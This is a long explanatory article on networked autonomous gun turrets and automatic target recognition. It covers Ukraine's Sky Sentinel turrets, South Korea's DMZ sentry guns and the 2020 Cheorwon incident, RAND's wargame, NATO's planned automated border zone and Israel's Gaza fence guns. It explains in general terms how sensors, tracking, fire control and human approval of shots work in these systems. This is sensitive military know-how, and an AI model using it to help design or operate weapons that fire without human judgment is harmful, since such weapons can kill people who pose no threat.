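# Networked autonomous gun turrets and automatic target recognition

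## What a networked autonomous turret is and how it decides to fire

A networked turret is a gun on a powered mount. A computer or a remote operator aims it, and it shares target data and commands with other guns, sensors or a command post. Many turrets also run automatic target recognition software, which detects an object in sensor data and assigns it to a class such as drone, bird or person. Armies, police forces and border guards want these turrets because a few operators can watch over a border, base or city that would otherwise need a crew at every gun. But because the guns share sensors, software and radio links, a fault in any of these can affect all the guns at once.

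In the autumn of 2026, an air-raid siren sounded on the northern outskirts of Kyiv, and an uncrewed heavy machine gun turned towards the part of the sky where Russian attack drones were expected. Its operator, in a command post tens of kilometres away, only had to press a button once to confirm the shot, and the gun was firing seconds later.

Інше ТВ's *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026) carries the account by BBC News Ukraine journalists who were standing near the gun, a Ukrainian Sky Sentinel turret, and had to run for cover. The turret uses the 12.7 mm Browning M2, a machine gun designed almost a century ago. A private company, Carmine Sky, runs a network of these turrets in the city. The expected drones were Shaheds, Iranian-designed, propeller-driven drones that carry a warhead into the target.

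### The parts of the network

A wide-area sensor, here a radar, searches for targets. Radar covers far more sky than a camera on a gun can, but it returns only a rough position and speed, with no picture. The turret receives that position and turns its own camera toward it. Engineers call this cueing, which means using one sensor's data to point another sensor or a gun.

The camera has a narrow but much better view. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja ma drony odrzutowe, a Ukraina karabin z „komputerowym okiem”* lists the parts around the machine gun on a Sky Sentinel: an optical head, a rangefinder, the motors that turn the mount, and an automated fire-control module, which is the aiming computer. A bullet takes time to arrive, so the gun has to aim ahead of the drone's present position by a distance called the lead. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky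 Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, the software works out the drone's speed and trajectory, allows for wind and calculates the lead.

UNITED24 Media belongs to the Ukrainian state's own fundraising platform, so its praise for the product should be discounted somewhat. It also reports the developers' claim that a millimetre of play in a moving part can make a shot miss by tens of metres, which is easy to check. If the play is ten centimetres from the pivot, the aim is off by one hundredth of a radian. At two kilometres, that is a miss of 20 metres, several times the wingspan of a Shahed.

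A data link connects the gun to the command post. Carmine Sky's post in Kyiv is deep underground, where operators watch walls of monitors and run many turrets at once. An earlier BBC report, published in translation by Nasha Niva as *Ukraine launched the world's first 'private air defense system'*, placed the same company's operators in a bunker or command centre only hundreds of metres from their guns. The same gun can work in both arrangements, but a more distant post needs a longer link and depends more on it.

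Carmine Sky's post also answers to the Ukrainian Air Force. Nasha Niva reports that the Air Force gives private units their target designations, access to its airspace monitoring and permission to open fire, and that any radar a company buys has to feed into the Air Force's system. The operators of a private turret therefore depend on a national network for much of what they know.

### From a radar return to a burst of fire

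Strictly, an engagement is the sequence from choosing a target to firing at it. With the steps before and after included, the sequence is detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Software now does most of the detection by flagging radar returns or patches of an image that stand out from their background. People place the sensors and set their sensitivity, then mostly wait for the software to flag something.

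Machines have taken over tracking too. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. The software predicts where the object will be a moment later, compares the prediction with the next measurement, corrects the estimate and repeats. Gunners used to do the equivalent by eye, which often worked against propeller drones flying at about 180 km/h but works badly against the Geran-5, a jet-powered Russian drone that cruises at 450 to 600 km/h. At 600 km/h, it covers a kilometre in about six seconds, according to Rzeczpospolita, and in that time a gunner must find it, judge how far ahead of it to aim, and fire.

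Ukrainian anti-drone turrets differ in whether the machine or a person classifies the target. UNITED24 Media says the Sky Sentinel's first task is to tell a bird from a Shahed drone. Less than a month later, a police inspector in Donetsk region with the call sign Vegas said that the Khyzhak turret can help find a target, but that only a human can decide whether it is a bird, a drone or something else, according to BNT's *Украинската полиция използва роботизирана турела за сваляне на руски дронове*.

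Identifying whose drone it is falls mainly to people and the organisation behind them, as does the decision to fire, at least in Kyiv. UA.News' *A laser designed to shoot down Russian Shahed drones*, which summarises the BBC journalists' report, says that the guns do not open fire on their own, and that both Air Command, which coordinates the operators, and the duty officer have to approve.

Firing is mechanical again. If the software has worked, the barrel is already following the drone when the operator presses the button, so the press authorizes the shot but doesn't aim the gun.

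Somebody then has to work out whether the burst hit. The camera may show the drone breaking up, or the track may simply stop, which also happens when a drone drops behind a building. Software can easily report a lost track, but confirming a kill usually requires a person to examine a picture or wreckage. People outside the command post have less evidence. Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* reported the Air Force's announcement of 5 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita observed that the Ukrainian side had given no number of interceptions and released no footage of particular ones. The newspaper treated the announcement as an official claim of success that nobody could yet verify independently, which seems right.

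### A class is not an identity

"Recognition" covers three tasks that fail in different ways: detecting that something is there, classifying what kind of thing it is, and identifying whose it is or which one it is. Calling an object "a drone" classifies it, while calling it "an enemy drone" also identifies it. A sharper image will often improve classification without improving identification.

Sometimes a target's class is almost enough to tell which side it belongs to. A Shahed flying toward Kyiv can be treated as Russian, but both armies fly small quadcopters near the front. Crewed aircraft can carry identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query and reply that shows they are friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, or its equipment may have failed. This is one reason the Air Force's permission matters in the Ukrainian arrangement, because its officers have far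 better information than a turret's camera can provide about which of their own aircraft are in the air, and where.

The gap is wider on a land border. Software can assign the class "person" from a thermal image, but that class includes soldiers, smugglers, farmers and children, none of whom carries a transponder.

A recognition system can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, in which it classes a harmless object as a target, and a miss, in which it fails to detect a real target or classes it as harmless. The software typically gives each object a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which an object counts as a target. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, by amounts that depend heavily on the test conditions, but somebody must still choose a threshold based on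 what the gun is guarding and what lies behind the target. Over a city, a miss may let a warhead reach a power station, while a false alarm sends heavy bullets over the rooftops at a bird. Carmine Sky's representative told the BBC journalists that people must take shelter when the turrets are working. If the system is set to target people, a false alarm can kill someone who posed no threat.

The software may correctly label a friendly drone "drone", and the gun may then shoot it down. A test that scores only whether the software distinguishes drones from birds would count that label as correct. Testers have to check separately for the identification error, which is the failure to recognize the drone as friendly.

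### Who aims and who chooses

Press accounts describe the Sky Sentinel and Carmine Sky's guns in at least three ways. Odessa Journal's *Private air defense unit integrated into Ukraine’s national air defense network*, citing an adviser to the defence minister, describes remotely controlled machine guns. Kyiv Independent reports that artificial intelligence aims the guns. Kyiv Post quotes the developers as saying that the turret "detects, tracks, calculates the trajectory, and fires. All autonomously." These claims are about different things, and any of them can be true without the others.

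Remote control means that the operator is away from the gun. A gun that an operator steers by hand from a distant room, using a camera and a joystick, is remote-controlled but has no autonomy. Automatic aiming means that the system keeps the barrel on the target, even if a person picks every target. Automatic selection means that software picks the targets, which can happen even with a soldier standing beside the gun. Most people who worry about autonomous weapons have automatic selection in mind.

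The three are hard to tell apart at the Kyiv command post. The BBC journalists saw operators holding ordinary game controllers and write that the operators use them to direct the turret at the target on the screen and open fire. In the same article, they write that the turning and aiming are automatic. The operators may use the stick to point the camera at roughly the right patch of sky before the software takes over, or as a fallback when the software loses the drone.

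Sources also disagree on whether a human must approve each shot, and this disagreement is harder to explain. In 2025 ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»* called the Sky Sentinel autonomous but said it needs human authorisation before firing. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a summary of a paper on the turret, describes it as detecting, tracking and engaging drones autonomously. In October 2026 the Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said such turrets can find targets and open fire without an operator's direct involvement, according to Кравченко's *Українські військові вперше збили російські реактивні БпЛА з роботизованих турелей*. A few weeks later the BBC reported that the operator confirms each shot. Rzeczpospolita also noted this inconsistency in public descriptions.

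Most likely, Ihnat and the developers were describing what the equipment can do, and the journalists were describing what the operators in Kyiv are allowed to do with it. If so, the human confirmation is a rule or a setting, and whoever commands the network could change it without visibly changing the gun. For Kyiv in November, the journalists' version deserves more weight because they visited the command post, even if the company was their guide.

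### In, on and out of the loop

One example can illustrate the three usual terms for this: the Kyiv gun facing a single approaching drone, with only the setting changed.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire at a target until a person approves. When the software detects a drone, it marks the drone on the operator's screen and keeps the barrel trained on it, but the operator must press a button before the weapon can fire. If the operator is busy with another screen, the drone gets through.

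With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The screen and barrel look the same as before, but if the operator is busy elsewhere, the gun fires at whatever the software has marked. UNITED24 Media writes that the operator "simply monitors the system", which would fit this arrangement, but the sentence is about aiming and may not apply to firing.

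A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects targets and fires with nobody in a position to intervene. The command post might be empty, or the link might have failed while the gun was set to continue without it.

The usual argument for loosening human control is speed. Carmine Sky says its guns have an effective range, within which they have a useful chance of hitting, of about two kilometres. A drone flying straight at the gun covers that distance in 40 seconds at 180 km/h and in 12 seconds at 600 km/h. The company says fog cuts the range to about 500 metres, which the faster drone covers in three seconds, and the bullets' flight takes up part of that time. In three seconds an operator can press a button but can hardly study a picture, and has no time to call Air Command. Air Command presumably gives its approval earlier, for a stretch of sky or a period of alert, so that only the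 operator's button press applies to the individual drone. How effective that press is as a safeguard depends on what the operator can see and how many other guns need attention at the same moment.

### What travels over the link

Raw images take the most bandwidth. Each turret's video stream uses millions of bits a second, and compression and transmission both add delay. A drone flying at 600 km/h moves about 80 metres in half a second, so an operator aiming by hand over a slow link would aim at where the drone had been. Long-distance remote control of a gun against fast targets therefore more or less requires automatic aiming at the gun. Images still give a person the chance to disagree with the software. If the picture freezes or breaks up, the operator may no longer have good grounds for pressing the button, even if it still works.

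A track contains much less data, consisting of a position, a speed, a time, a class and perhaps an identity. One radar can supply tracks to many guns, which provides most of the benefit of networking. But the guns then depend on measurements and classifications made elsewhere. If the radar's clock or alignment is slightly off, every gun points at the wrong place, and any wrong label also reaches every gun. A camera on the turret gives some protection, because the turret has to find the object in its own image before it can aim, but an operator who has just read "drone" on the screen is already primed to see one.

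Orders to fire need almost no network capacity, but they are the most consequential messages the network carries. Each order must be genuine, arrive in time and apply to the right track. The effect of a broken link depends on how the gun is set. If the gun waits for approval, it stops firing and the defenders lose its cover. If it fires unless somebody stops it, it keeps firing and the defenders can no longer intervene. Designers can make the second kind of gun stop firing whenever it loses contact, but it is then useless in an attack that damages communications.

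### Naval origins

Automatic guns of this kind began at sea, where a low-flying missile could leave a ship's crew only seconds to react. The American Phalanx, a six-ton mount with a 20 mm cannon, entered production in 1978 and could already detect, evaluate, track and engage targets automatically. More than 20 countries now have it on their ships, according to UNITED24 Media. Using such a gun on a warship in open water is relatively safe because few harmless things fly fast and low straight at the ship, though accidents still happened. In the 2000s the US Army put Phalanx guns on trailers to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Manufacturers have continued to adapt naval mounts for land. The British firm MSI-Defence Systems began adapting its Seahawk ship guns for use against drones on land in 2020–2021, according to Aeronaut Media. The border guns that South Korea and Israel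 developed in the 2000s differed more from the naval model, because their targets were people on foot, who move slowly enough for an operator to examine them and whose intentions no sensor can measure.

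## Sentry guns on the Korean border and in NATO's border plans

South Korea began developing a gun of this kind in 2003. The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a buffer strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide, has separated it from North Korea since the 1953 armistice, and the North's forces outnumber the South's by roughly two to one. Guarding the strip takes many soldiers, who mostly watch an empty landscape. Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's arms maker, worked with Korea University on a robot sentry called the SGR-A1 and had prototypes in 2006. Shin Hyun-don of the defence ministry said the aim was to hand the guard and observation work of front-line soldiers to a robot system.

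Another South Korean company, DoDAAM Systems, later built a rival called the Super aEgis II. Both guns reportedly went to the DMZ for trials and became common examples in arguments about killer robots. Little public evidence exists on what either could do, and much of it comes from the makers.

### What the makers claimed

Crane, in *Samsung Developing Armed Sentry Robot for Security Missions*, described an SGR-A1 with low-light and thermal zoom cameras and a machine gun firing standard 5.56 mm infantry rifle rounds. The projected price was about $200,000. Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, wrote that the recognition software could tell people from animals and other objects.

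Published specifications list the SGR-A1's detection range as up to four kilometres by day and two at night. These figures presumably apply to clear air, which the DMZ often lacks. They also list an effective firing range of 3.2 km, which is hard to believe for a 5.56 mm light machine gun. Armies usually put the useful range of such a weapon at a kilometre or less, so 3.2 km looks more like the maximum distance its bullets can travel.

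IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* reports that the Super aEgis II can use computer vision to detect human targets and fire at them autonomously within a range of three kilometres. DoDAAM's sales pitch was that its gun never sleeps and can see in the dark. Both are real advantages over a conscript on night duty when it comes to detecting people, but the gun still has to identify the people it detects.

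### A soldier, an intruder or somebody giving up

Enemies are easier to tell from other people in the DMZ than almost anywhere else, because hardly anybody has a reason to be there. The SGR-A1's designers could therefore presume that anyone in front of the gun was an enemy, and give that person a chance to prove otherwise. The gun issued a voice challenge and listened for an access code. If it didn't receive the correct code within a short time, it could sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its main weapon. An operator could override it and talk to the person through a microphone and loudspeaker.

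The gun's spoken challenge is a form of identification friend or foe, and like other such systems it can't recognise a friend who doesn't give the right reply. A South Korean soldier on patrol may have forgotten the code or be too badly hurt to speak. Sound also takes about six seconds to travel two kilometres, and a microphone on the gun could not pick up a shouted reply from that far away. The challenge therefore works only within perhaps one or two hundred metres, while the cameras detect people much further out. Between those distances, the software can identify a target only as a "person".

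A North Korean who wants to surrender doesn't know the code. North Korean soldiers occasionally cross the zone to defect, and until they stop and put up their hands they look much like infiltrators. A 2007 photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2012) shows the robot being tested with a "surrendering enemy soldier", so the developers had evidently thought about this.

Software can fairly easily recognise that a cooperative man has his arms up when he is nearby and in good light. It can estimate where his shoulders, elbows and wrists are and check whether the wrists are above the shoulders. This gets much harder at long range. Suppose a zoom camera spreads a view one degree wide over 1,000 pixels. At three kilometres that view is about 52 metres across, so each pixel covers about five centimetres. A standing adult is then around 34 pixels tall, which may well be enough to label the shape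 a person, but a forearm is only about two pixels wide, and mist or heat shimmer can easily obscure it.

Better lenses would help with that, but the gesture would still be ambiguous. People also raise their arms to climb a fence or carry a pack across a stream. People who are surrendering may instead kneel, lie flat, wave a shirt or walk slowly forward, and a wounded man may be unable to do any of these. Surrender also happens over time, so a single frame can suggest a surrender that isn't happening or miss one that is. If the software accepts the gesture too readily, attackers have a reason to fake it, but if the software is too strict, the gun will shoot people whom the laws of war protect.

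A human operator has the same blurry picture, but he can tell the person to drop the bag and turn around, then watch what happens. If the operator is in a bunker and only the gun is at risk, he can wait several minutes.

### Could the SGR-A1 fire without approval?

A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described the SGR-A1 as having two modes, one in which a soldier fires the gun and a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode" in which the robot fires it. Several large news organisations repeated this. In 2010 Samsung Techwin's spokesman Huh Kwang-hak denied it, saying the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures."

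Accounts of how the guns worked in practice mostly support Huh. StrategyPage's *Robots Take Over the Danger Zone* (2007) described software that spots a person and alerts an operator, who decides whether the person is hostile and whether to shoot. StrategyPage thought software could in theory make the firing decision, but that this had not yet happened with machine-gun turrets. When South Korea put two robots armed with machine guns and grenade launchers into the DMZ for a trial in 2010, Engadget reported that they monitored the area on their own and alerted a command centre, while humans controlled the weapons. Human Rights Watch wrote in a photo caption that the robot could fire "if a human grants the command" and called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon. The caption carries some weight because Human Rights Watch campaigns against autonomous weapons and had good reason to call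 this one autonomous if it could.

In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) reviewed the conflicting reports. He concluded, in a passage reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that nobody could be sure the gun had an autonomous function, and that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to one if it did. He cited Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who said that the South Koreans had received a lot of bad press over autonomous killer robots on their border. Velez-Green's point about motive is fair, but if Samsung would have denied an autonomous mode whether or not it existed, outsiders can learn very little from its denial, which isn't evidence that the mode existed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Velez-Green worked, left out his caution when it introduced the essay, stating that the robot can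 "autonomously identify and destroy targets."

Some of the sources may have been describing what the equipment could do and others how soldiers used it, as with the turrets in Kyiv. That explanation fails if Huh meant "cannot" literally and was speaking of every version of the gun. It seems likely that, with modest changes, the software could have detected and fired on targets without a person, and that South Korean soldiers decided whether to fire the guns they actually used.

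### The guns in the guard posts

South Korea has kept secret how many SGR-A1s it deployed. Later reports from the border describe simpler guns. According to Yang's *Three Unresolved Questions About the GP Shooting*, the South Korean military announced in 2016 that it had completed a remote firing system for its front-line posts. Soldiers in a control room could watch distant movement day and night and fire from there. The military promised that the system would improve accuracy and reduce deaths among soldiers. The weapon in the case described below is the K-6, a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun, on a remotely operated mount.

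Soldiers sometimes fire these guns by mistake. Stars and Stripes (2025) listed three cases. In January 2023, a soldier fired four rounds near the border from a KR-6, the remotely operated variant of the K-6. On 27 April 2025, a soldier at a guard post inside the DMZ fired a single round, which hit a reinforced door, and another accidental discharge followed in late May. So in the spring of 2025, at least some posts still had people beside the machine guns, two decades after the project to replace soldiers with robots began.

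### The exchange of fire on 3 May 2020

The best-documented test of the remote firing system took place on a foggy Sunday morning at a guard post in Cheorwon, in the central part of the DMZ. Yang Nak-gyu, a defence reporter at the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy, reconstructed the sequence of events from military officials' accounts.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:41 | Rounds from a North Korean guard post hit the wall of the South Korean post |
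| 7:45 | The whole crew is at battle stations |
| 7:51 | The deputy commander finds three bullet marks on the wall; the crew finds a fourth at 8:05 |
| 7:56 | The battalion commander, on his way to work, orders return fire |
| 8:01–8:04 | The crew tries to fire the remote-controlled K-6, which does not work; three attempts to clear the fault fail |
| 8:13 | The regimental commander, following events over video, orders the crew to use a K-3 light machine gun, and they fire 15 rounds at the lower part of the North Korean post |
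| 8:18 | The division commander orders the crew to fire a K-6 by hand, and they fire 15 rounds at the post's observation room |

The military blamed a broken firing pin, the small metal rod that strikes the cartridge. In his later article, Yang wrote that the barrel had burst. Either mechanical fault could just as well have stopped a manned gun, but the consequences were more awkward with a remote mount, which was meant to keep people away from the gun position. Asia Economy had earlier reported that an assistant gunner worked on the K-6 there three times while under threat from a North Korean heavy machine gun.

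Other accounts differ on basic points. StrategyPage (2020) identified the failed gun as a Super aEgis II, while the Korean reports name the K-6. StrategyPage also wrote that North Korea had admitted an accident by inexperienced troops and expressed regret. However, United Nations Command (2020), the American-led body that oversees the armistice from the southern side, found that the North Koreans had acknowledged its request for information but never formally answered it. StrategyPage's version is therefore a poor basis for claims about how the Super aEgis II performs under fire.

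United Nations Command reported on 26 May that both Koreas had broken the armistice. North Korea fired four 14.5 mm rounds at 7:41, and South Korea replied 32 minutes later with two volleys and two broadcast warnings. The investigators could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired on purpose. Stars and Stripes later wrote that the investigation could not determine which side started it, but the Command's statement clearly puts the North Korean fire first. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. probe finds both Koreas violated truce in gunfire exchange* (2020) reported no known casualties on either side and called the exchange the first shooting inside the zone in about two and a half years.

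The South Korean military judged the North's shots accidental, because visibility was only 500 metres to a kilometre and the North Koreans were changing shifts. Yang doubted this because the four bullets had landed within a metre or two of each other, which he took as a sign of careful aim. But he also said that both armies usually keep the guns in their posts fixed on the post opposite, so that they can hit it in fog or at night. If that is right, someone who knocked the trigger by accident would have produced the same tight group of holes. Despite the military's judgment, the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* called the firing a provocation.

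### Would a faster gun have made it worse?

Critics of automatic fire argue that it removes the pause in which commanders judge what the other side intended. The commanders at Cheorwon had such a pause. The battalion commander gave his order 15 minutes after the first impact and five minutes after the deputy commander found the marks. He could not have known whether the shots were deliberate, since a multinational team with weeks to investigate could not determine this. The broken K-6 then added 12 minutes, from 8:01 to 8:13, during which his superiors could have cancelled the order, but the regimental commander ordered the crew to use a different gun.

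Half an hour of human deliberation still ended in 30 rounds fired at the North Korean post, which somewhat weakens the critics' case. But the delay was useful. By 8:13 no more fire had come in for half an hour, so the commanders knew that the four rounds were not the start of an attack, though not why they were fired. They chose a limited reply, aimed the first volley low and broadcast warnings. A gun set to return fire automatically would have shot back within seconds, while the North Korean crew was still at its weapon and perhaps trying to understand what it had just done. The crew would then have had to decide, under fire, whether to shoot again.

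An SGR-A1 might not have fired that morning. Its designers meant it to watch for people approaching on foot, and its cameras would have had trouble seeing the North Korean post in that fog. The worry applies to a gun connected to sensors that detect incoming fire and authorized to return it.

Supporters of remote guns counter that a state can hold fire longer when no soldier's life depends on shooting first. This is plausible for a lone figure walking towards a fence, as in the surrender case, but the Cheorwon incident gives it little support. The soldiers there were behind concrete, nobody was hurt, and the first weapon they tried was designed to let them fire without exposing themselves. When it failed, others had to carry a K-3 across the post and fire it by hand. South Korean troops are supposed to act first and report later, and some critics saw a breach of that rule because the battalion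 commander, not the post's own commander, had ordered the first reply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that a battalion commander normally gives the order to fire heavy weapons such as the K-6, although a post commander may act before it comes. Yang also reported criticism that the post could not return fire quickly, while the military insisted that the reply was not late. An army under such pressure would probably use a more reliable remote gun to reply sooner.

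The accidental KR-6 burst of January 2023, also of four rounds, is a useful comparison. According to a Philippine News Agency report, apparently about the same incident, all the bullets landed south of the border line and the unit immediately told North Korea by repeated broadcasts that the firing was unintentional. The North showed no particular reaction. The bullets hit no guard post, which must have helped a good deal, but perhaps the announcement helped too. People need a minute or two to realise that a gun has gone off by mistake and get to a loudspeaker, so if the other side's guns return fire within seconds, they will do so before the announcement.

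Velez-Green's essay claimed, more ambitiously, that a robot sentry can raise the threshold for aggression and so make war less likely. Presumably attackers will be less tempted to cross if they expect a gun that never tires at every crossing point. Four stray or deliberate rounds from a guard post can't test that claim, since nobody was trying to cross. But a finding from a wargame that RAND published in the same month as the Cheorwon findings, or shortly before, counts against it.

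### RAND's wargame

In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues examined what happens to a crisis when machines make some of the decisions. Wong described the game they used in an interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (RAND, 2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all sides have artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

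Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves in the game. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, which had little effect. The Americans and Japanese then held a large exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China moved to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

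The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The American and Japanese forces then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered striking Chinese carriers next.

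RAND found that players used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, a bit like a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window, and that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This is a problem for Velez-Green's argument, although RAND was considering allies and fleets more than border fences.

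The finding about speed is less evident in the Sasakawa account than one might expect. The missile attack seems to have resulted more from misunderstanding and a sense that destroying a machine is a minor act. China sank a robot ship because nobody would die, and the response brought crewed vessels into the fight. People taking turns in a room can imagine decisions at machine speed, but they don't experience them. For border guns, the greater willingness to destroy machines may be the more relevant lesson. A soldier who would hesitate to fire at a manned guard post may well feel freer to fire at an unmanned one, and its owner would then have to decide how strongly to retaliate for a broken robot.

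RAND also compared different mixes of people and machines. Escalation was less likely, and mistakes did less harm, when people made the decisions and machines were exposed to attack, which is roughly how the American and Japanese side played. It was more dangerous for machines to make the decisions while people were exposed, which was closer to China's approach. Caution put the American and Japanese side at a disadvantage, because it spent most of the game reacting to Chinese moves.

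All this comes from a game with an invented scenario and invented weapons. RAND calls its report exploratory, and the Sasakawa account points out that the outcome of a wargame depends on who plays it. The game was run once, with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same players would have reached the same outcome with ordinary weapons. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a better design. The Washington think tank ran a series of crisis games in 2023 as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. However, those games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not how fast the weapons fired. RAND's game is best used as a source of possibilities to check, one of which is now fairly close to an official plan.

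### NATO's automated zone

In January 2026 Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, a German officer at NATO's land command in Izmir, told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag about a plan for the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus. NATO calls it the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line or, in later statements, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. Its most novel part is a strip near the border with no permanent garrison, where an invader would encounter machines first.

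Aktuálně.cz's *NATO chystá revoluční změny. Před ruskou agresí se chce bránit nevídanou cestou* gives the fullest summary of the interview. Radars, microphones, cameras, satellites and four-legged robots would feed data to software, which would analyse it and share the results with every NATO member in real time. Larger stocks of weapons and the usual troops would be positioned behind the strip. Forests, marshes, bunkers and anti-tank ditches would serve as obstacles. Lowin did not expect civilians to have to move, and said the equipment would switch on only under imminent threat.

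Antena 3's *„O zonă fierbinte” la granița cu Rusia* lists the plan's weapons as armed drones, partly autonomous combat vehicles, ground robots and automatic air and missile defences. The list does not name fixed machine-gun turrets. The plan is relevant because it would connect sensors to weapons as a networked turret does, but over several thousand kilometres and across the borders of allied states. According to UNN's *Deterring Russia*, Lowin also thought the concept suitable for protecting civilian infrastructure such as airports, where it would be absurd to presume that everyone in view is an enemy.

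Lowin was firm that people would decide on the use of weapons, but reports differ on how directly they would be involved. Aktuálně.cz reports him saying that a human must always make the final decision, and SITA's *NATO plánuje automatizovanú zónu na hraniciach s Ruskom* also leaves any decision on lethal weapons to a human. Antena 3 reports that the decision will always remain "under human responsibility". A commander who switches on a zone at dawn and lets it fire all day is in some sense responsible for it, but would be a human on the loop at best. The wording in the first two reports suggests that somebody would approve each target.

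The officers working on the plan have since described it in terms closer to the looser reading. *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (Ruitenberg, 2026) quotes Brigadier General Chris Gent, also of the land command, who wants sensors along the whole flank to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". Effectors are weapons and anything else that acts on a target. One obstacle he named is that member states give different permissions for letting autonomous sensors fire weapons. Those differences would be much smaller if every state had already agreed that a person approves each shot.

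NATO is aiming for an arrangement in which people make the decisions and machines face the danger, which is the safer mix according to RAND's analysis. Gent spoke of machines "taking the risk and absorbing that risk for you". Wong's team had considered whether this might lead to a war in which robots destroy each other and few people care, but in their game that lasted only until the first people died. This hardly matters in a full invasion, because the escalation has already happened. It matters in smaller incidents, such as a Russian patrol straying over the border, because NATO's machines would then be facing Russian soldiers.

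The project is still at the trial stage. Antena 3 reported pilot projects in Poland and Romania and a goal of having the whole system in place by the end of 2027 if possible. Gent told Ruitenberg that German forces tested ground robots and anti-drone equipment in Lithuania in September 2025, that a December test in Finland focused on communications, and that Latvian troops tried out ground robots in May 2026. By July the project had been nicknamed the "Kill Web", as in the title of *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026). TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, from 20 August 2026, still described the network as a plan. Each country decides for itself whether and how to join.

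Those national decisions will settle who approves a shot when the sensor is in one country and the weapon in another. At Cheorwon, the question went from battalion to regiment to division within a single army, and a reply still took half an hour. Along the Baltic border, it could involve two governments with different rules, and a drone crossing in peacetime would leave them little time to confer. Gent's example was whether to shoot such a drone down at all, given the risk from falling wreckage.

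## The remote gun towers on the Gaza fence

The Israeli army began using remotely fired machine guns on its border with the Gaza Strip in 2008. The border is about 60 km long, roughly a quarter the length of the Korean DMZ. A battalion commander could approve a shot, so requests did not have to pass through three headquarters, the process that slowed South Korea's return fire at Cheorwon. Rafael, a state-owned Israeli arms maker, developed the guns and markets them as Sentry Tech. The system's Hebrew name is Roeh-Yoreh ("sees-fires"), and English-language reports also call it See-Shoot or Spot and Strike. On 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas, the militant group that controlled Gaza, knocked out many of the guns with small drones and broke through the fence.

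### Pictures instead of territory

The idea dates from before Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in September 2005. Gabi Ashkenazi, then the army's outgoing deputy chief of staff, expected that his soldiers would soon have little ground on which to stop attackers before they reached Israel. He wanted a network of cameras to "transform depth, which we'll lack, into time", according to Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza*. Soldiers who saw an attacker early could choose when and how to respond, and fewer patrols would have to risk ambushes and booby traps.

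Each gun sits under a metal dome on an unmanned tower. When an operator presses a button, the dome opens to reveal the gun, which has a camera beside it. Reports from 2010 differ on how far apart the towers are. Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010) puts one every few kilometres, while The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* puts one every few hundred metres. StrategyPage (2010) calculated that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole border, or about one every 3.6 km. That matches the spacing in Haaretz, whose reporter watched the operators train. The National may have also counted ordinary watchtowers.

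Ground sensors and aircraft showed the operators where to look, and fibre-optic cables linked the guns to the control rooms, at least in the 2007 design. Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) described the command centre at Kissufim, where six soldiers aged 18 and 19 watched black-and-white screens. Whoever fired the guns sat in the single seat on a raised platform in the middle. In fog the soldiers switched to radar, which can't show whether somebody is carrying a rifle or a hoe. All four battalion headquarters had similar centres, so there were four firing seats for 60 km of border.

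### From a figure on a screen to a shot

The army gave the firing job only to women, for manpower reasons, and chose lookouts with at least a year's experience on the Gaza border. Their week-long course on the gun included a two-day psychological workshop.

The firing procedure began with a lookout who knew one stretch of border well enough to recognise the Palestinians who lived there or often visited. She judged from a person's gait and what he was carrying whether he might be an attacker, a step the army called "incriminating". Her shift commander checked the screen and, if she agreed, alerted the battalion's operations room. There, the battalion commander or his deputy decided whether to have the operator open the dome as a warning, fire near the person to scare him off, or shoot him. After that decision, a qualified lookout took the firing seat and aimed with a joystick. An officer in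 the adjacent room controlled one of the gun's two safety catches, so the operator could not fire alone. The whole procedure took less than two minutes, according to Haaretz.

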